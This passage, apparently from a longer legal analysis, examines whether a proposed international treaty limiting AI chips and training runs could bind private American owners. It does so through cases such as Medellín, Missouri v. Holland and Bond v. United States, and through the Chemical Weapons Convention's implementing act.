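Roberts placed Bush's memorandum in the third *Youngstown* category, where a President acts against the will of Congress. He reasoned that when the Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty, it understands that the treaty will not become domestic law by itself, so a President who gives it that effect alone acts against that understanding. An international promise can become domestic law through a self-executing treaty or a statute, and the President cannot complete either one alone. The President's duty to execute the laws did not authorize the memorandum, because the *Avena* judgment was not domestic law. The administration also cited the long practice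 of settling international claims by executive agreement, but Roberts considered that power too narrow to support an order to state courts.

Together, *Youngstown* and *Medellín* would be a serious obstacle to a President who tried to collect privately owned chips under a non-self-executing treaty. Truman lost even though he had a war and a plausible emergency and left the mills in place, much as the MIRI draft would leave a large data center in place under supervision. In reasoning that fits chips well, Justice William O. Douglas added that only Congress could authorize a seizure, because the government must pay the owner and only Congress can provide the money.

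Roberts wrote that a President may comply with a non-self-executing treaty by other lawful means. For chips, these might include moving hardware that federal agencies already own, refusing export licenses or negotiating with the large companies. An existing statute might also authorize some of the required measures, in which case the order would fall into Jackson's strongest category. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report computing clusters equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar order could help the government compile a register of chips, but a reporting requirement would not oblige companies to surrender them.

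### The MIRI draft under the *Medellín* test

The central provisions of the MIRI draft would probably fail the test. Article V opens with "Each Party ensures" and also provides that "each Party locates, inventories, and consolidates" the covered clusters. A government lawyer would certainly point out that this present tense sounds a little firmer than "undertakes to comply". But ratifying the treaty would not by itself ensure anything about a private company's chips. Investigators would have to find the clusters, and officials would have to decide which ones could stay and where to send the rest. Another clause requires governments to consolidate chips into fewer facilities if the international inspectorate asks. A judge facing an uncooperative owner could not tell from Article V where the chips should go or when.

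Article IV, on training, has the same structure. Each government agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. If an American company trained a model above the limits, the United States would be in breach, but the article itself places no obligation on the company.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also contains provisions that American courts could more easily apply directly. Under Article X, contract terms that try to stop whistleblowers reporting violations "are void and unenforceable". If a company sued a former employee for breaking such a contract, a judge could refuse to enforce it, as the judges in *Ware* refused to accept the Virginia debtors' defense. Article V itself states that the resale of parts from decommissioned chips "is prohibited" without the inspectorate's permission. Courts can treat one provision of a treaty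 as self-executing and another as not, so an owner might be subject to the resale ban but have no enforceable duty to hand over a working cluster. The contrast also weakens the government's case on consolidation, because the draft uses more direct language elsewhere.

At the other extreme, Article IX requires governments to enact or amend statutes where they need them to punish banned research. Stevens cited a similar promise to adopt legislation, in a 1951 treaty on plant pests, as an example of wording that rules out self-execution. Article V, which covers chip consolidation, contains no such promise. The government could argue that the drafters would have mentioned statutes there if they had thought them necessary. The drafters' commentary weakens this argument because it cites two acts of Congress as precedents for controlling private industry. Courts consult a treaty's drafting history,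 but this commentary comes from a private nonprofit and would count for little unless the negotiators adopted it.

The provisions on disputes also suggest enforcement outside American courts. Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation notifies the government concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An unresolved complaint goes to the Executive Council, which can require more monitoring, order the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. The draft provides for no proceeding against an owner. The United States could block a finding against itself in the council, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution.

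This parallel with the Charter is imperfect. Roberts believed that the Senate had deliberately kept the option of ignoring an ICJ judgment. A Senate that approved the MIRI draft would have accepted Article XII, which allows other members to sabotage or even bomb hardware if they have credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. It would be odd to say that those senators had wanted to keep the option of noncompliance. Still, *Medellín* requires a rule that a court can apply to an owner, and threats against the country do not create one.

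Other countries' practice would offer little guidance at first, because a new treaty has no record. The executive branch's view could favor enforcement this time, since an administration that had negotiated a chip treaty and wanted to collect the chips quickly would have good reason to call it self-executing. Judges would probably trust that interpretation more if the President had given it to the Senate before the vote than if government lawyers first raised it in court.

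### The dissent and the critics

Breyer thought the majority was wrong to look for the answer in the treaty's wording. Britain almost always requires an act of Parliament to apply a treaty, whereas the Netherlands can apply many treaties directly. Negotiators from such different systems have little reason to write a clause about self-execution, so its absence "proves nothing at all". He preferred to ask whether the provision concerns property, contracts or other matters that courts handle every day, or war and peace, and whether it contains definite standards. He would also ask whether judges would have to invent a new kind of lawsuit or come into conflict with Congress or the President.

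A chip treaty would meet only some of the criteria in Breyer's dissent. Its threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents and its 120-day deadline are definite enough for a court to apply, and the dispute would concern property. But the treaties Breyer had in mind gave private people rights to inherit, trade or recover damages, while this one would impose burdens on them. The government would also need a new kind of lawsuit to enforce it. Breyer's examples of matters better left to the other branches included military hostilities and the handling of nuclear material. Inspections designed to prevent a dangerous technology look more like those examples than like an inheritance in Oregon. The MIRI draft might therefore need an act of Congress even under the dissent's approach.

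The law professor David Sloss makes a more basic objection in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* (2012). He argues that later courts have wrongly merged two questions that Marshall asked separately. The first, what the treaty obliges the country to do, is a matter of treaty interpretation. The second, which part of the government must do it, is a matter of American constitutional law. Courts now search the treaty for an intention about the second question, although the negotiators usually had none.

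Under Sloss's approach, a chip owner could not win just by pointing out that Article V is addressed to governments. The court would have to decide whether the Constitution reserves the compulsory taking of private property to Congress. *Youngstown* is strong evidence that the President needs a law authorizing the taking, but the steel seizure did not rest on a treaty, and the Supremacy Clause makes treaties law too.

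Bradley (2009), in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, defends the majority's result. He argues that the framers put treaties in the Supremacy Clause to stop the states from violating them, not to let courts control whether the national government complied. He also argues that a rule can be the law of the land before any court can enforce it. In 1934, Congress let President Roosevelt make it a crime to sell arms to two warring South American countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The statute was already federal law before Roosevelt acted, but prosecutors could not charge anyone with breaking it until he did. Bradley thinks a treaty can likewise leave its domestic effect to Congress or the President.

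Past cases fit Bradley's account fairly well. He cites a study by the law professor Tim Wu, which found that American courts had consistently enforced treaties against states but often declined to enforce them when they thought doing so would conflict with the wishes of Congress or sometimes the President. This pattern suggests that judges would look hard for a sign of what Congress wanted, though it does not settle the case of a chip company, which is neither a state nor a branch of the federal government.

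### What the Senate can declare

The Senate can remove much of this uncertainty when it consents to a treaty. In the early 1990s, it began declaring that human rights treaties were not self-executing. In 1992, for example, it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with such a declaration covering the first 27 articles. According to Bradley, courts have consistently treated these declarations as decisive, but Sloss and other critics have questioned whether the declarations are valid under the Supremacy Clause.

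The Senate made these declarations partly to settle the question before anyone went to court and to ensure that any change in Americans' legal rights also went through the House. Both reasons would apply at least as strongly to a treaty that affected some of the country's most valuable industrial property. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote, so a minority could demand a declaration of non-self-execution as a condition of its support.

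After *Medellín*, the Senate began stating more often and more formally whether it considered a treaty self-executing. In September 2008, for the first time, it attached declarations to some extradition, tax and legal-assistance treaties saying that they were self-executing. Supporters of a chip treaty could ask for a similar declaration. Bradley notes some doubt about whether such declarations are valid, and the law professor Carlos Vázquez has questioned whether the Senate can use them to give a treaty domestic force.

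Even a valid declaration would not fix Article V as MIRI wrote it. A court would know that the President and the Senate wanted the article to operate as federal law, but the article would still cover only what governments must ensure, and the declaration could not add a rule about where owners must send their chips.

### Wording addressed to owners

Different wording could change the result. Suppose the treaty provided that "every owner of a covered chip cluster in the United States shall deliver it to the facility that the Secretary of Commerce designates, within 60 days of written notice", and made this duty enforceable in federal court from the day the treaty took effect. This clause would identify who must act and give a judge a definite rule. Together with a clear statement to the Senate before the vote, it would satisfy most of what Roberts asked for. He wrote that a President who wants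 a treaty to have domestic effect can negotiate language that plainly provides for it.

Such clauses are rare. Stevens cited one in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified. The clause requires members to enforce the decisions of a chamber for seabed disputes as if their own highest courts had made them. Congress sometimes passes a statute to carry out a treaty even when the treaty is strongly worded. It did so for a treaty on investment disputes that requires members to treat arbitration awards as binding and to enforce the sums awarded like final judgments of their own courts.

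China and the other members would not need to accept the same procedure, because the negotiators could put the American clause in a separate annex and let each country choose its own method. Getting the clause through the Senate would be harder, since senators would be voting to take private property without the participation of the House. Even this clause could not appropriate money to pay owners or, on the usual view, make it a crime to refuse to surrender the hardware.

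### Thresholds that change after ratification

A harder problem would arise if the treaty were self-executing and the Director-General of the international inspectorate later used the emergency power to lower the threshold. The treaty could then cover a private owner's cluster that was exempt when the Senate voted.

*Avena* is a useful comparison because it too was an international body's decision under treaties the Senate had already approved. Roberts accepted that a treaty could make an international tribunal's judgments binding in American courts, as long as the arrangement was consistent with the Constitution. But he was uneasy about Medellín's argument, partly because it would have left American courts unable to question the ICJ's reasoning. Owners could make the same complaint about a threshold that an official abroad had set without a hearing.

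The D.C. Circuit considered a closer case in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol phased out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but allowed its members to agree on exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency's rule for 2005 violated the conditions the members had set for these exemptions. It said, among other things, that the agency had not fully subtracted existing stocks from the new production it allowed.

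The court ruled for the agency. It held that agreements the members reached after ratification were political commitments, which countries enforce through negotiation, and not law that a federal court could apply. If they were law, an international body would be making rules for Americans without the procedures the Constitution requires. The court read the protocol and the Clean Air Act in a way that avoided deciding whether that would be unconstitutional.

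An emergency change under the MIRI draft would be more vulnerable than the methyl bromide exemptions in *NRDC*, because the United States took part in those decisions, whereas the Director-General could lower the threshold alone for thirty days. Article XIV also lets the Executive Council amend the main text by consensus, and the amendment then binds every member. With only two countries on the council, an American representative and a Chinese one could rewrite owners' duties without another Senate vote. A court that followed *NRDC* would probably enforce the limits the Senate had approved and leave any later ones to diplomacy.

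Congress could deal with this in implementing legislation by letting a federal agency adopt new thresholds as regulations. Stevens mentioned another method, in which an international decision takes effect in the United States only after a waiting period that gives the President and Congress time to intervene. His example, a statute on international fishery agreements, sets the period at 120 days, which would be too long for the MIRI draft's emergency changes. Congress would have to set a much shorter period for those or give the agency emergency powers.

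## Missouri v. Holland (1920): what a treaty adds to the power of Congress

A chip treaty worded like the MIRI draft would probably need implementing legislation, and Congress can pass a law only if the Constitution gives it the power. In *Missouri v. Holland*, the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that protected wild birds, holding that a valid treaty can give Congress a power it might otherwise lack. The decision concerned a statute, so it does not show that a treaty alone can command private owners, though readers sometimes take it to mean that a treaty can do almost anything. Congress could probably regulate AI chips even without a treaty.

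### From the 1913 bird law to the 1918 act

In March 1913, Congress used the Agriculture Department's appropriation act to put migratory birds under federal protection and allow federal limits on hunting them. Even some supporters doubted that the law was constitutional. In *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), the Supreme Court had upheld a state's control over the hunting of its wild game, and judges of the time read federal powers narrowly. According to *Missouri v. Holland*, a Princeton University casebook chapter, Senator Elihu Root suggested that the United States first sign a treaty protecting the birds.

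Jacob Trieber, a federal district judge in Arkansas, struck the law down in *United States v. Shauver* (1914). The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas did the same in 1915, in the case of a man accused of shooting forty wild ducks. The U.S. Department of Agriculture complained that newspapers were exaggerating the Kansas decision, since each ruling applied only in its own district and a federal court in South Dakota had upheld the law. The government appealed the Arkansas case to the Supreme Court, which heard it once and asked for a second argument. The government dropped the appeal before the second argument because it had a treaty by then.

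The United States and Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign policy, signed the *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1916) on August 16, and the Senate consented thirteen days later. The convention banned the hunting of insect-eating birds all year and of most game birds between March 10 and September 1. In Article VIII, the two governments agreed to take "the necessary measures" themselves or propose them to their legislatures. Congress responded with the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of July 3, 1918, which made it unlawful to kill, capture or sell the listed birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations allowed.

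Judge Trieber, who had struck down the first law, upheld the second in June 1919. According to a government release in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's archive, the defendant was a Memphis man charged with killing and possessing one robin.

That same year, Missouri's legislature told the state's attorney general, Frank McAllister, to look into stopping the federal game inspectors. McAllister was a keen duck hunter, and the federal warden Ray Holland had caught him poaching. McAllister sued Holland in federal court on the state's behalf, lost, and appealed. On April 19, 1920, the Supreme Court ruled against Missouri seven to two. Justices Willis Van Devanter and Mahlon Pitney dissented without giving reasons.

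### Holmes's argument

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the short majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Missouri relied on the Tenth Amendment, but Holmes noted that it reserves to the states or the people only the powers that the Constitution has not given to the federal government. The Constitution expressly gives the President and the Senate the power to make treaties. Because it also lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers, Holmes concluded that the statute was valid if the treaty was.

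Holmes spent only one sentence on the validity of the statute, but few people at the time would have objected. In *What if Everyone Thought Congress Could Expand its Powers in Implementing Treaties?* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the law professor Duncan Hollis describes Jean Galbraith's research on congressional practice before 1920. Galbraith found that supporters and opponents of a strong treaty power both accepted that Congress could pass laws to carry out valid treaties. She thinks this agreement encouraged the growing practice of treating treaties as non-self-executing.

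The harder question was whether the treaty itself was valid. Missouri argued that a treaty could not do what Congress could not do alone, and two courts had ruled that Congress could not regulate these birds. Holmes did not decide whether those courts were right, because he thought a treaty had to meet a different test. He wrote that there might be urgent national problems that an act of Congress could not deal with but that "a treaty followed ..." could.

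Missouri also claimed to own the birds within its borders. Holmes called this "a slender reed" because nobody possesses wild birds, and ownership begins with possession. A bird in Missouri today might have arrived yesterday and could be a thousand miles away in a week. He added that treaties had overridden state law on private matters since *Ware v. Hylton*, a case about Virginia debtors. He also thought the country had a very important interest in saving birds that provided food and protected crops, and could protect them only by working with another country.

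Holmes wrote that he was not denying that the treaty power had limits. He noted that the bird treaty did not violate any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, and he stressed the need for international cooperation. But he said it was "open to question" whether a treaty needed anything more than the proper formalities to be valid. Some readers feared this meant a treaty could override even the Bill of Rights.

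Bradley (2013), in *Bond v. United States and the Treaty Power Debate*, calls that remark careless. Holmes had compared two phrases in the Supremacy Clause, which covers laws made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution but treaties made "under the Authority of the United States". Bradley explains that the framers chose the broader phrase to cover treaties older than the Constitution, especially the 1783 peace with Britain. Justice Hugo Black gave the same explanation in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*.

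Holmes stressed the need for international cooperation, and that need is at least as clear for AI chips as it was for migratory birds. An American limit on AI training would achieve little if Chinese companies could ignore it. But Holmes also relied on the fact that the bird treaty violated no express prohibition in the Constitution, and the Takings Clause is an express prohibition. *Holland* therefore does not weaken an owner's claim to payment.

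### The statute that bound the hunters

The 1916 treaty was in force for almost nineteen months before Congress made it a federal crime to break its rules. The government's brief, published by the archive Lone Dissent, told the Supreme Court that the case concerned "an act of Congress creating criminal offenses". Holmes also wrote of a treaty followed by an act. Nobody asked the Court to enforce the treaty directly against a hunter. Under *Medellín*, a judge would probably read Article VIII as a promise of later measures.

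The dispute was also between a state and a federal officer over which government could make hunting rules, so the Court did not have to decide when a private owner must give something up. The hunters lost the chance to shoot birds that did not belong to them. Congress was more careful with birds that people owned, and the 1918 act allowed farmers to breed migratory game birds and sell them for food. A company's processors are much more like farmed birds than wild ones, because the company has bought them and keeps them in a locked building.

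The decision would still help the government defend a self-executing chip treaty, because a state or an owner could not defeat the treaty merely by arguing that its subject normally belongs to the states. But the government would need a treaty that a court could apply directly to an owner, and *The Schooner Peggy* is the better precedent for that.

### Chips as articles of commerce

The bird treaty mattered in 1920 because courts then read Congress's other powers narrowly, including its power to regulate commerce with foreign countries and among the states. The government argued in its *Holland* brief that this commerce power already covered migratory birds, so even the 1913 law had been valid. The Supreme Court later took much the same view, and in 1979 it called the assumption that the commerce power did not reach migratory wildlife "clearly flawed".

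*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows how far the commerce power now extends. Diane Monson grew marijuana at home in California for medical use, which state law allowed. In August 2002, federal agents destroyed her six plants. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress had no power over marijuana that people grew and used within one state and never sold. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by six votes to three, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

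Justice Stevens relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which the Court had let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm because the combined wheat of many such farmers affects the national price, even if one farmer's wheat hardly does. Stevens reasoned that Congress could similarly fear that homegrown marijuana would enter the national market and undermine federal drug laws, and he did not require proof that this would happen. He wrote that banning possession of an article of commerce within a state was a common way to regulate trade in it, and he cited federal bans covering eagles, biological weapons and nuclear material.

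AI chips are an easier case than Monson's plants because manufacturers and cloud companies trade them, or time on them, across state and national borders. The most doubtful case is still the university with an old cluster that it uses only for research. But its chips are interchangeable with those on the market, and it could sell them or rent them out over a network. Congress could reasonably conclude that exempting such clusters would let people carry out banned training runs on them.

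The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had nothing to do with commerce and was not part of a larger regulation of economic activity. Congress would therefore have a stronger legal case for a full set of rules on registering, selling and using AI chips than for a bare ban on owning them. The three dissenters in *Raich* thought this distinction rewarded Congress for writing broader laws.

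*Raich* also does not decide whether the government must pay owners for what it takes, because Monson and Raich did not bring a claim under the Takings Clause. They wanted a court order to stop federal agents from enforcing the drug law against them. Federal law had banned marijuana long before Monson planted hers, whereas most chip owners bought their hardware lawfully and the treaty would change the rules afterward.

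### A power the government has hardly used

In *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court was asked to reconsider *Holland*. The day before the arguments in November 2013, the law professor Peter Spiro wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bond v. United States and the Non-Use of the Treaty Power* that, apart from *Bond* itself, he knew of no case in which the government had used a treaty to do something it could not have done under another power. Former State Department lawyers had pointed to the Controlled Substances Act, the law at issue in *Raich*, because it also carries out a 1961 drug treaty. Spiro replied that the commerce power was enough to support it.

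One reader offered a counterexample, a 2007 law carrying out an agreement with Russia on polar bears. Part of the law regulates subsistence hunting by indigenous people, which is hard to describe as commerce. Spiro answered that Congress's power over Native American affairs probably covered this, and perhaps the commerce power did too, since the bears cross national borders. He added that even if he was wrong about the bears, a single example in almost a century would nearly prove his point.

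*Resurrecting Missouri v. Holland* (Spiro 2008) had already made this argument in more detail. In the 1950s, Senator John Bricker campaigned for a constitutional amendment, one version of which would have reversed *Holland*. Yet Bricker conceded that the executive branch acted as if the Court had never decided the case. One version of the amendment fell one vote short in the Senate, 60 to 31, and President Eisenhower weakened support for the amendment by agreeing not to pursue human rights treaties. Later administrations often checked that a treaty would not require changes to state law before they sent it to the Senate.

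Spiro thought this history could mean either that politics protects the states well enough without help from judges, or that the government has left the power unused for so long that *Holland* no longer describes the Constitution in practice. A chip treaty would not force anyone to choose between these interpretations, because government lawyers would almost certainly defend its implementing legislation under the commerce power first and cite *Holland* as a backup. Most of that legislation would probably survive if the Court overruled *Holland*.

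The Controlled Substances Act also offers a model for letting a federal agency adopt the MIRI draft's new thresholds as regulations. When an international agreement places a drug under control, the Act lets officials skip some of the usual steps for classifying it.

### Feathers acquired before the ban

The Supreme Court considered the bird laws again in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), a dispute over private property. Traders in Native American artifacts owned objects decorated with the feathers of protected birds. The objects were older than the federal protections, but regulations under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and the Eagle Protection Act banned their sale. After the government prosecuted two of the traders, they and others sued, arguing partly that the ban took their property without compensation. All nine justices ruled against them.

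The traders pointed out that a 1972 treaty with Japan required a ban only on sales of birds that hunters had taken illegally. Justice William Brennan answered that the bird treaties set minimum protections and Congress was free to go further. A chip owner could likewise face stricter duties under an implementing statute than under the treaty. Brennan also accepted that Congress had a practical reason to ban sales of old feathers, because nobody could reliably tell them from new ones. Chips with serial numbers are easier to trace than feathers, but Brennan did not require Congress to choose the least burdensome method.

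On the takings claim, Brennan compared ownership to a bundle of rights and held that destroying one of them, the right to sell, was not a taking when the owner kept the rest. The traders could still possess their artifacts, move them, give them away, leave them to their heirs and perhaps charge people to see them. He also cited *Jacob Ruppert, Inc. v. Caffey* (1920), which upheld a ban on selling beer already in stock, although the ban must have been ruinous for the brewers.

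This reasoning would give the government a good defense if it banned the sale of AI chips but let owners keep and use them. A company might lose a great deal of resale value, especially since chips age quickly, but under *Andrus* a loss of expected profit is a weak basis for a takings claim. The defense would be weaker if the law also restricted how owners could use the chips, because idle servers are unlikely to earn money as exhibits, a use that remained open to the owners of the artifacts in *Andrus*.

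*Andrus* does not protect an order to hand over the chips. Brennan began his analysis by noting that the regulations did "not compel the surrender of the artifacts" and involved no physical invasion or restraint. He called it "crucial" that the traders kept the rights to possess and transport their property. An owner who had to deliver a cluster to the government would lose both rights, along with the right to sell. Even an owner who kept the chips under monitoring could distinguish the case, because inspectors would be in the building and the hardware could not leave without permission, whereas the traders could take their feathers anywhere.

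## Bond v. United States (2014) and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. The treaty itself did not impose court-enforceable duties on American companies. Congress created those duties in a 1998 act, which the MIRI drafters cite as a precedent for controlling chips. In *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court later had to decide whether that act covered a woman who had used chemicals to try to give her husband's lover a rash.

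### What Congress added to the treaty

The Convention, like the MIRI draft, places its duties on governments. In Article I, each member "undertakes never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The UN Charter provision that the Court refused to enforce in *Medellín* also used the verb "undertakes". Article VII then requires each member to forbid people and companies in its territory to do what the Convention forbids governments to do, "including enacting penal legislation". Chief Justice Roberts (2014) therefore treated the Convention as non-self-executing in *Bond v. United States*.

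Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law that October, almost eighteen months after the Convention took effect. The Act makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, acquire, own, possess or use a chemical weapon. The penalty is prison for any term of years or, if the crime kills someone, death or life imprisonment. The Attorney General can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation.

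The Act defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. It covers any chemical that can kill or injure through its effect on the body, unless the holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that use. A company that holds phosgene to make plastics therefore commits no crime, although armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War.

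A person convicted under the Act forfeits the property used in the crime and, on a literal reading, everything else he owns. In an emergency that endangers life or health, a judge can order the property seized before prosecutors file charges and without hearing from the owner. The owner must also reimburse the government for seizing, storing and destroying it.

These powers are strong, but they are a limited model for collecting chips because they take contraband away from criminals and leave lawful chemicals with their owners. A chip treaty could not easily draw that line, since the same H100 can train a banned model or run a permitted one. The MIRI draft therefore covers clusters by their capacity, whatever the owner intends to do with them. The Act's closest parallel to how the draft treats a law-abiding data center is the inspection of chemical plants.

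The Act is better evidence of what the President and Congress thought the Convention could not do by itself. They evidently believed that only a statute could create the crime and the resulting forfeiture. Congress also expressly authorized the President "to implement and carry out" the Convention, which would have been unnecessary if ratification had already given him that power over private companies. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Article VII called for legislation and lawmakers often legislate out of caution. Still, the executive branch did not try to inspect commercial plants under the treaty alone. Those inspections began only in 2000, about three years after the Convention took effect, whereas the MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to gather their chips.

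### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business whose owner had refused to let him in. The government could obtain that warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

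Congress applied similar rules to the international inspectors. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". What happens next depends on the type of inspection:

- **Routine inspection.** The government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if the government swears, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectors selected it properly. For the less dangerous chemicals, this means that a computer picked the site at random.
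- **Challenge inspection.** Another country can demand one if it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The judge also receives whatever evidence the accusing country supplied.

Anyone who willfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law. Together, these provisions seem to let an owner refuse inspectors who ask for consent, but not those who return with a warrant.

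An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to allow the greatest possible access during challenge inspections, while "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property and searches. The negotiators did not assume that ratification would remove those obligations.

Congress also added protections that the Constitution probably did not require. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies need not fear prosecution for unrelated violations. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. The President may refuse any inspection that he thinks would threaten national security. If the United States kept that power under a chip treaty, China would surely want it too.

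The warrant rules would make it harder to enforce chip controls through a treaty alone. A criminal search warrant requires a suspected crime, and on the usual view a treaty cannot make something a crime. A judge might issue an administrative warrant under a self-executing treaty with a detailed inspection plan, but the MIRI draft does not contain such a plan for individual American sites. Without a statute, inspectors could visit owners who consented and perhaps known owners under a court order, but they would find it very hard to search for hidden clusters. Permanent monitoring would also be a problem because warrants under the 1998 Act must state when an inspection begins and ends.

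### Claims for property taken

Congress expected that inspections might cause companies losses, especially of trade secrets. The Act therefore lets owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if an American official or an international inspector takes their property without just compensation. Owners may also bring claims of up to $10,000 in federal district court. The Act waives the government's immunity from these suits and treats any such taking as having been for a public purpose.

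The owner must give a year's notice, during which the State Department tries to obtain redress by diplomacy. If the United States pays for an inspector's misconduct, it must try to recover the money. The Act bars an inspector responsible for the misconduct from American arms sales and bank loans for at least ten years, unless he repays the whole amount.

An owner has good reason to want a provision like this. The Takings Clause restrains the US government, and an inspector from an international organization is not a US official. The treaty exception, which keeps some treaty-related claims out of the Court of Federal Claims, might also have blocked a claim. Congress expressly addressed the first problem and probably addressed the second by giving the court jurisdiction over these claims in particular.

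But the provision would fit chips badly. Its paragraph on the burden of proof applies to "any civil action" for a taking, yet it requires the owner to show that someone disclosed or took proprietary information. Congress evidently had stolen formulas in mind. A company that had lost seventeen processors would have to explain to a judge why the paragraph did not fit its case. Congress also did not set up a scheme for buying lawful equipment from its owners, because the Convention did not require them to give it up.

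### A private quarrel under an arms control law

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006, her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her husband was the father. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought potassium dichromate, a photo-printing chemical, on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. Both chemicals can kill in high doses, but everyone agreed that Bond wanted only to cause a rash.

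The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes touched them only once, slightly burning her thumb, which she rinsed with water. The local police did nothing despite her repeated calls, and finally told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras, which recorded Bond stealing mail and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. She argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault and that the Constitution left such crimes to the states.

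The case reached the Supreme Court twice. In 2011, the Court held that a private person, not only a state, may argue that a federal law exceeds federal power, so a chip owner could make that argument too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit then upheld Bond's conviction, relying on *Holland* to reason that a statute implementing a valid treaty is itself valid.

The government had told the trial court that it was not relying on the commerce power, which might have been enough to uphold the prosecution because Bond had stolen one chemical from a manufacturer and ordered the other online. The second appeal therefore appeared to force the Supreme Court to decide whether *Holland* was correct.

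### The majority's clear-statement rule

In June 2014, all nine justices ruled for Bond. Roberts wrote for six of them and avoided the constitutional question by concluding that the Act did not cover what she had done. He reasoned that states traditionally punish local crime, and that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over that role unless Congress has made that clear.

The Act's definition seemed to cover Bond completely, because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was not peaceful. Roberts answered that the definition's breadth created doubt about what Congress meant. Taken literally, the definition would make a federal criminal of a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. He reasoned that no ordinary speaker would call Bond's chemicals a weapon, that the treaty was about war and terrorism, and that Pennsylvania had its own laws against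 assault. The government's lawyer had also conceded that leaving Bond unpunished would not cause an international incident.

Roberts stressed that the case was unusual. The government could still use the Act against terrorism, assassination and acts that might cause mass suffering, and he mentioned a man convicted of possessing enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people. The law professors Golove and Lederman point out that this presumably includes crimes within one state that involve no foreigners. If so, the majority did not object to treaty statutes that reach purely domestic conduct, so long as it resembles what the treaty is about.

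Both supporters and opponents of a broad treaty power criticized the ruling. Opinio Juris' *Silences in the Bond Case* (2014) faults the majority for never asking whether courts should interpret treaty-implementing statutes differently from ordinary ones. If a court narrows such a statute, the United States may no longer meet all its obligations under the treaty.

A court would be less likely to read a chip statute narrowly. Regulating AI clusters is not a traditional job of state police, and China would certainly care whether a large American data center had escaped the treaty. But a careless definition could still invite a narrow reading. Suppose Congress covered every collection of processors with more than sixteen H100-equivalents, without further detail. A top-end gaming computer has about a fifth of an H100's capacity, so a gaming café with ninety of them would own a covered chip cluster.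 A judge might well conclude that Congress did not mean to reach the café's owner, as Roberts did about the parent with the goldfish. To avoid this, Congress would have to name the hardware and the private conduct it meant to reach, including gaming cafés if it wanted to cover them.

Roberts wrote that his rule applied to the statute, "unlike the Convention", and that he did not need to interpret the Convention. *Bond* therefore does not settle how strictly a court should read a self-executing treaty that regulates Americans directly. A hardware owner would argue that such a treaty needs at least as clear a statement as a statute does, because the House never voted on it.

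### Scalia's attack on *Holland*

Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed that Bond should win but thought the Act plainly covered her. They therefore had to reach the constitutional question the majority avoided.

| Opinion | Supported by | Did the Act cover Bond? | View of the treaty power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Six justices | No | Not decided |
| Scalia | Scalia and Thomas; Alito on the statute only | Yes | A treaty gives Congress no new power to legislate |
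| Thomas | Thomas and Scalia; Alito on nearly all of it | Yes | A treaty must concern relations with other nations |
| Alito | Alito | Yes | A treaty cannot require Congress to punish conduct like Bond's |

Justice Scalia's opinion in *Bond v. United States* is the fullest judicial attack on *Holland*. The Constitution lets the President and the Senate "make Treaties", and it lets Congress pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying out federal powers. Scalia argued that together these clauses let Congress help make treaties, for example by paying negotiators or hiring "a bevy of spies" to watch the other delegations. Once a treaty exists, in his view, the clauses give Congress no further power because there is nothing left to make. To require Americans to obey the treaty, Congress must use one of its other powers, such as the commerce power.

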